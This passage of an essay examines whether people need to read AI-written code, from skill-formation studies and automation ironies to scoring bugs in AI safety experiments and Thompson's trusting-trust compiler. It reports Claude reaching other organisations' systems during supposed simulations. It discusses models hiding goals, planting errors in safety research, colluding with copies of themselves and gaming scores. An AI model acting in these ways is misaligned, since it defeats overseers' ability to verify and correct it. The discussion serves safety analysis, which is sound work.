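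Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in different ways. Four had it write all the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but scored 39%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. Another four repeatedly asked the assistant to check or fix their code. They took 31 minutes and had the lowest score, 24%.

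Two more people had the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood how the code worked, and also scored well. If that works for other people, developers could let agents write code and still learn from it. But two people are very little evidence, and programmers who ask good questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

AI doesn't always harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials from several fields, including one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised people's scores when they later worked without it. Those who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts.

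Shen and Tamkin's result is about failing to gain a skill, not losing one. It is worrying for junior developers, who may never learn to debug if an agent always does it for them. It doesn't show that someone who has debugged programs for 20 years will forget how, and none of these experiments followed experienced programmers for long enough to find out.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers in other industries faced this problem long before coding agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants where machines did the routine work and a human operator had to take over if something went wrong.

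Her argument starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and so automate as much as they can. The operators are left with whatever the designers couldn't automate, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and they also have to deal with emergencies. But skills fade without use, as she wrote in a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018). Because the machine now does the everyday work that kept the operators in practice, they are less prepared for the hardest cases. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes her remark that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

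*AI and the ironies of automation* applies this idea to people who supervise AI agents. The idea also fits the plan to have agents handle routine changes and leave risky ones to people. A developer who no longer reads simple changes to the shop's pages will have had less practice when its login check needs review.

Bainbridge's operators had to take over when the machine could not cope. A coding agent can often handle the rare cases too, and some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a team meets ten very hard faults a year and its developers, who are in practice, fail to solve one of them. After some years with agents the developers are out of practice and fail to solve half of the hard faults they get:

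| Hard faults the agent solves | Left for people | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 of 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

The team is worse off if the agent solves five, no worse off if it solves eight, and better off if it solves nine, even though the team's developers have become much less skilled. So a good enough model can make up for lost skill, and models are improving quickly.

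But the table applies only if the team knows which faults the agent has failed to fix. Claude's repair of Vendetect stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and failed tests revealed this. If the tests had passed, finding the problem would have required someone to notice that Claude's explanation was wrong. So Bainbridge's argument seems to apply more to judging whether a repair is right than to making it. A second model can do some of that judging too, except where both models make the same mistake.

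### The precedent of assembly language

Most programmers stopped reading assembly language once they trusted compilers, with little obvious harm. Reading source code may also become a speciality that most developers can do without.

Compilers were at fault much less often than models are, and programmers who used them kept debugging. They traced faults through Fortran or C instead of machine instructions, using much the same reasoning. Someone who only describes a program and tries out the result gets less practice at that reasoning, though they may get better at testing.

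A profession can keep a skill without every member having it. People who write compilers or analyse malicious software still read machine code, and other developers depend on them. Software companies could keep a few experts in reading source code in the same way. They would have to train these experts deliberately, because junior developers have mostly learned to read code through ordinary work that they would no longer do, such as fixing small bugs and answering reviewers' comments.

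### Who does well with an agent

If people needed to understand code to direct an agent, programmers should get much better results than everyone else. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked for this difference in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic used a model to infer each user's occupation, how well they knew the task, and whether they achieved what they wanted. It counted a success as verified only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation.

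In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. When Anthropic included partial successes, the rates were 89% and 88%. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, possibly because managers are more likely to tell Claude when it has done what they asked.

Knowing the task made a bigger difference. Anthropic defines "expertise" as knowledge of the problem, so an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they know exactly which rules a Python script must enforce. Novices had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, while other users did so 5 to 7% of the time. Colleen Fabisevich showed this kind of expertise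 when she spotted the wrong assumption in her retirement planner without being able to code.

These figures are evidence that people can direct agents without being able to program, at least to the point where the software seems to work. They are much weaker evidence that nobody needs to read the code. The order page that showed strangers' addresses would have passed its tests and pleased its owner, so Anthropic's method would probably have counted it as a verified success. Occupation is also a rough guide to coding ability, since many scientists and analysts program well. The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it rated expertise partly by whether users corrected Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell whether anyone went on to use the code.

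Over the same seven months, the share of sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. This may mean that less code was broken, which would be good. It could also mean that new programmers get less practice fixing code, which is how Shen and Tamkin's participants seemed to learn debugging.

### What a longer study would need to measure

Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour per person, but they say skills ideally form over months or years. Records of how people work can cover longer periods but don't easily show what caused a change. For example, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that different cohorts of learners practised differently, but it could not establish that AI was the reason.

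A large company could run a better study by dividing its developers at random. One group would leave all coding to agents, while the other would also write and debug code by hand for one day a week. The company would include both beginners and experienced developers, since beginners may fail to learn what experienced developers are slow to forget. Every six months for several years, it would measure:

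- how many planted faults each developer finds in the program they work on, and how many in an unfamiliar one. A drop only in their own program would mean they had lost track of it, while a drop in both would suggest they were losing the general skill.
- how often they reject an agent's repair when it is wrong, and how often they reject one that is right.
- how many faults they find with an agent's help, compared with the agent alone. If developers add nothing to what the agent finds, losing the skill has little practical cost for that kind of fault.
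- how quickly those who have got worse recover with practice. If two weeks are enough, a company could retrain people when it needs them, though not during an outage.

Getting people to follow the rules would be difficult. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in another, after stricter warnings, 25% did. The researchers then switched recruitment services and checked screen recordings. A company would need to record how much code its developers wrote by hand. It should still compare the groups as originally assigned, because the developers who secretly use an agent on their day without one may be those who already find debugging hardest.

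## Unread code in AI research and safety work

An error in the code that scores a safety test on an AI model can go unnoticed, because the code still produces a normal-looking score. A company may rely on that score when it decides whether to release the model. An error in the online shop's refund page is easier to catch, because a customer who receives the wrong amount eventually complains. AI companies also write code that trains models and code that restrains them, for example by blocking dangerous requests.

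Mistakes in this work can be hard to notice and hard to undo. Fixing a bug in training code does not fix a model already trained with that code. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists mishaps that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), another commentary, mentions a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. People could have made either mistake without AI.

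A language model may write the code used to test similar models. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so it probably helps write many of the tests that newer versions of Claude have to pass.

### Why experiment code is hard to check

In November 2024, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, a newsletter on making AI systems do what people intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisp task as one with clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. In a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, it says reasonable experts may disagree. Leike has since written that most alignment research is not very crisp and that judging it takes research taste.

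Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give writing code for an experiment as an example of a crisp task. It is less crisp than models' strong results in programming competitions suggest. In a competition, a computer compares each program's output with the official answers, but a new experiment has no official answers. Tests can show that the code runs and that the data reaches the right place, but not that the code measures what the researcher intended.

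Bowkis and colleagues partly concede this, writing that tasks that appear crisp "contain many judgement calls about details". In one of their examples, an agent builds a test of whether a model is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The model under test might see the name and behave better than usual. The code would pass ordinary tests, but a researcher who glanced at the file would probably see the problem.

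### A scoring bug that passes every test

In one kind of alignment experiment, a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers want to know how much of the strong model's ability survives the poor supervision, which they measure as the performance gap recovered:

(score with weak supervision − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

Suppose there are 100 questions. The weak model gets 60 right, and the strong model gets 80 right when it learns from correct answers. An agent compares two training methods, A and B, and writes the scoring code. That code divides the number of right answers by the number of answers given, when the researcher meant the number of questions. The mistake matters only if a model leaves some questions blank:

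| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, blank | 66, 34, 0 | 63, 22, 15 |
| Correct score | 66% | 63% |
| Correct share of the gap recovered | 30% | 15% |
| Score from the faulty code | 66% | 74% |
| Share of the gap recovered, from the faulty code | 30% | 71% |

Method B is half as good as method A but appears more than twice as good. The agent's tests check that ten right answers out of ten score 100%, seven score 70% and zero score 0%. All three tests pass because none includes a blank answer. The researcher drops method A and spends months on method B.

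An agent told to raise the score would make this problem worse without intending to cheat. Under the faulty rule, a model that answered only 40 questions, all correctly, would score 100%, so an agent searching through hundreds of methods would tend to pick the ones that produced blanks.

METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had miscounted one missing survey response as a negative one. No general rule about blanks would have prevented this bug, because a blank should usually count as wrong on an exam but as missing in a survey, so somebody has to know what the resulting number is for.

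### Disappointing results get more scrutiny

Cherny's later steps of automation rely on agents to fix whatever seems wrong when the code runs. This works for faults that make the results look strange, but method B's 71% looks like a success, so it would not prompt a fix.

Researchers usually look harder for a mistake when a result disappoints them. Suppose a group's code contains 20 bugs, of which 10 make results look better and 10 make them look worse. The group investigates its disappointing results more closely, so it finds 8 of the bugs that make results look worse but only 3 of those that make them look better. Of the 9 bugs that remain, 7 make results look better, so the group's corrections have introduced a bias.

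The same habit can protect existing opinion. If an unfashionable idea fails because of a bug, few people will be surprised enough to check. In safety research, the bias can also favor alarming results, since someone who hopes to demonstrate a new danger may accept them too quickly.

Two cases in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) fit this pattern, though neither necessarily involved AI-written code. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees thought Claude Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after a follow-up. They may have misread the question at first, though METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

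The other case was a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had some methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. Here the mistake had exaggerated the danger, so the company had good reason to look for it. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the report's other experiments, and both changes seem right.

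### Errors that surface too late

Bowkis and colleagues accept that scientists usually correct their mistakes eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Later experiments and theory overturned this belief, which had done little harm in the meantime. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, its developer may release it before anyone finds the error.

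The main concern is a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps study the safety of the next. Their work produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor. An error at one stage can therefore lead the company to use an unsafe model in the next assessment.

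Combining many studies may not help much if they share code. Suppose each of ten studies has a one in five chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). Now suppose all ten use the same scoring code, which has a one in 20 chance of containing a bug that hides every failure. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least one in 20, and adding a hundred more studies that use the same code wouldn't bring it below that.

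Much of the reassurance in METR's reviews currently comes from what happens after a model is released. In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Reviewing a separate argument, about the risk of AI automating research and development, METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the release.

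Learning about models by releasing them is reasonable while they are too weak to cause a catastrophe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, calls tasks "unsafe to verify" when finding out whether the work succeeded is dangerous. A company can safely test whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics, but giving a very powerful model the chance to seize control, to see whether it would, is unsafe.

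This argument applies much less to research on today's models, whose misbehaviour Bowkis and colleagues say is often easy to catch. It also doesn't show that reading code would prevent the worst errors, since many of them would come from misinterpreting experiments. A researcher could understand every line of a test and still wrongly conclude that a model that passes it is safe.

### Catching errors without reading every line

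Human researchers make coding mistakes too, so AI-written research should be compared with theirs. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find, partly because developers train models to produce work that people approve of, which leaves the errors people tend to miss. Their argument is plausible, but they do not measure error rates in the two kinds of research. They propose an exercise that could help, in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses an agent to try to find them.

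Automated checkers are also improving. They already work very well for theoretical results that researchers can state in Lean. But most safety research consists of experiments, and no proof can establish that a test measures honesty. The best automated checkers for experiments are other models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of such checkers. The company wanted to know whether Claude had reached the real internet during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. An agent-run search led to a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and turned up three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR.

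Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no further incident of similar severity. People could not have read that many transcripts, so the realistic alternative to an automated check was a much smaller manual one. But the first search gave no sign that it was incomplete, and people noticed the gap because they were preparing the material for another purpose.

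The most convincing alternative to reading code is independent replication. A second team could write its own scoring code from a description of the experiment and run it on the same answers. It would get 63% for method B where the first team got 74%, and somebody would then read the few lines that cause the difference. With agents, this takes little enough work to do for every important result. A person or a different company's model should write the second version, because two copies of one model may well treat blanks in the same way. Even a different model may not be enough, since the agents in the UT Austin example ran on different models and mostly made the same mistakes.

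Researchers can also check a test by running it on a model they deliberately trained to misbehave. If the model passes, something is wrong with the test.

Neither method helps if both teams share a false assumption, and replication can only affect a release decision if it finishes first. But they would catch many scoring bugs without anyone reading a whole project. Even so, I think a person should always read and understand the code that decides which data to include, what counts as a success and when to raise an alarm. This code is often a small share of an experiment, and a mistake in it changes every result.

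### Thompson's compiler

So far the faults have been accidents. In a lecture that he gave on receiving the Turing Award, Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that deliberate ones can survive even a perfect reading of the source code. Ken Thompson had helped to create the Unix operating system. The C compiler on Unix was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to build each new version. Thompson's trick had three stages:

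1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
2. He added a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it put both changes into the new version.
3. He built and installed this compiler, then removed both changes from the source code.

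From then on, the source code of the compiler and the login program was clean, but every new compiler built from it contained both changes. The login program therefore still accepted the secret password. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who rely on untrusted tools.

According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, Thompson confirmed that he had done this inside his own organisation. The source code could not reveal the trick, but a colleague discovered it after noticing that the compiler's file grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

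David A. Wheeler later described a more systematic defence. A second, unrelated compiler builds a new compiler from the suspect compiler's source code, and the new compiler then builds that source code again. If nobody has tampered with either original compiler, the result should match, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler builds from its own source. This works because untampered compilers must interpret the source code in the same way. But language models can write quite different programs from the same request even when nobody has tampered with them, so a team can compare only how the programs behave.

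Thompson's argument challenges both sides of the dispute over reading code. It shows that reading is not enough, since a careful reader of the login program would have approved it, and that every step in an automatic chain can be wrong if they all depend on the same tool.

### One model as author, tester and reviewer

A single model can now write an experiment, write its tests and review the result. If the model fails to account for blank answers, it may write code that divides incorrectly when answers are blank, leave blanks out of the tests and miss the error in review. A model with a hidden aim could also plant an error, or fail to report one planted by another copy of itself.

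The comparison with Thompson's compiler is limited because his compiler inserted the same change every time. Models often detect faults in their own work when asked, as Sun and colleagues found with security flaws. A second review by the same model therefore helps, though less than a review by an unrelated model.

Anthropic's risk reports cover deliberate faults. The report that METR reviewed in March described eight ways sabotage by a model could lead to catastrophe, including backdoors in code that would help later misaligned models and sabotage of safety research. METR agreed that each added little risk in the case of Opus 4.6. It was less sure that Anthropic's tests would detect misaligned goals if the model were hiding them, partly because models may recognise artificial situations.

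METR recommended using several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying their judgements, so that collusion or one model's tendency to miss certain problems would matter less. It also advised Anthropic to test its review processes, including the review of pull requests, by trying to get problems past them. A company that doesn't read its code needs this test most, because it otherwise can't see what its reviewer misses.

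### What METR concluded about later models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block harmful actions by its models. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Both are sensible precautions, but they are less independent than they look if Claude also does most of the pull request reviews.

METR has published several reviews of this report. In one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

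In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had much more access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers.

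METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions, and these reviews are not evidence that AI-written code made the results wrong. They matter here because outside reviewers often see only an experiment's reported result. If a report gives method B a score of 74%, a reviewer can question what the score means but can't find the faulty division without access to the code, or at least without replicating the experiment.

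### Whether a duty to understand would slow AI development

AI companies could adopt, or governments could impose, a rule that people must understand the code behind AI research. This rule would slow research, since human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. Some supporters see the slowdown as a benefit because it would keep development at a pace people could follow.

The Decoder reported in June 2026 that Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that the company would do so itself if its main competitors verifiably did the same. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the critic Nathan Calvin. Calvin had criticized the company for, among other things, spending heavily on speeding up AI research and retreating from promises to slow or stop on its own. Amodei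 argued that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. A duty that applied to every leading developer would avoid most of his objection to slowing down alone, though it might not bind developers in other countries.

A slowdown could also harm safety. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that making very powerful AI safe may take a huge amount of hard work in a short time, and that people are too slow and too few to do it all. Carlsmith thinks that there is "a real shot" at automating that work safely, but that failure is plausible. If safety researchers had to understand all their code while other teams did not, safety research would fall further behind.

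How much the duty would delay research depends on what limits the research. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that because AI is rapidly automating the technical work, the main constraint on alignment research is turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing which to pursue. If so, an extra day spent understanding the code would delay a project less than it seems, and might help the researcher ask a better question.

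The duty could also cover a small share of the code. Anthropic now merges eight times as much code as it did in 2024. If one line in 20 affected a safety result, people would have to understand 40% as much code as Anthropic merged in 2024 (8 × 1/20 = 0.4). The one in 20 is a guess, but even at one in eight, the amount would only equal the 2024 total.

A narrow duty would still need a better test of understanding than an approval. One method would be to ask the researcher, before an experiment runs, to predict what its code will do with a few awkward inputs, such as a blank answer for the scoring code, and then to run the code on those inputs to check the predictions.
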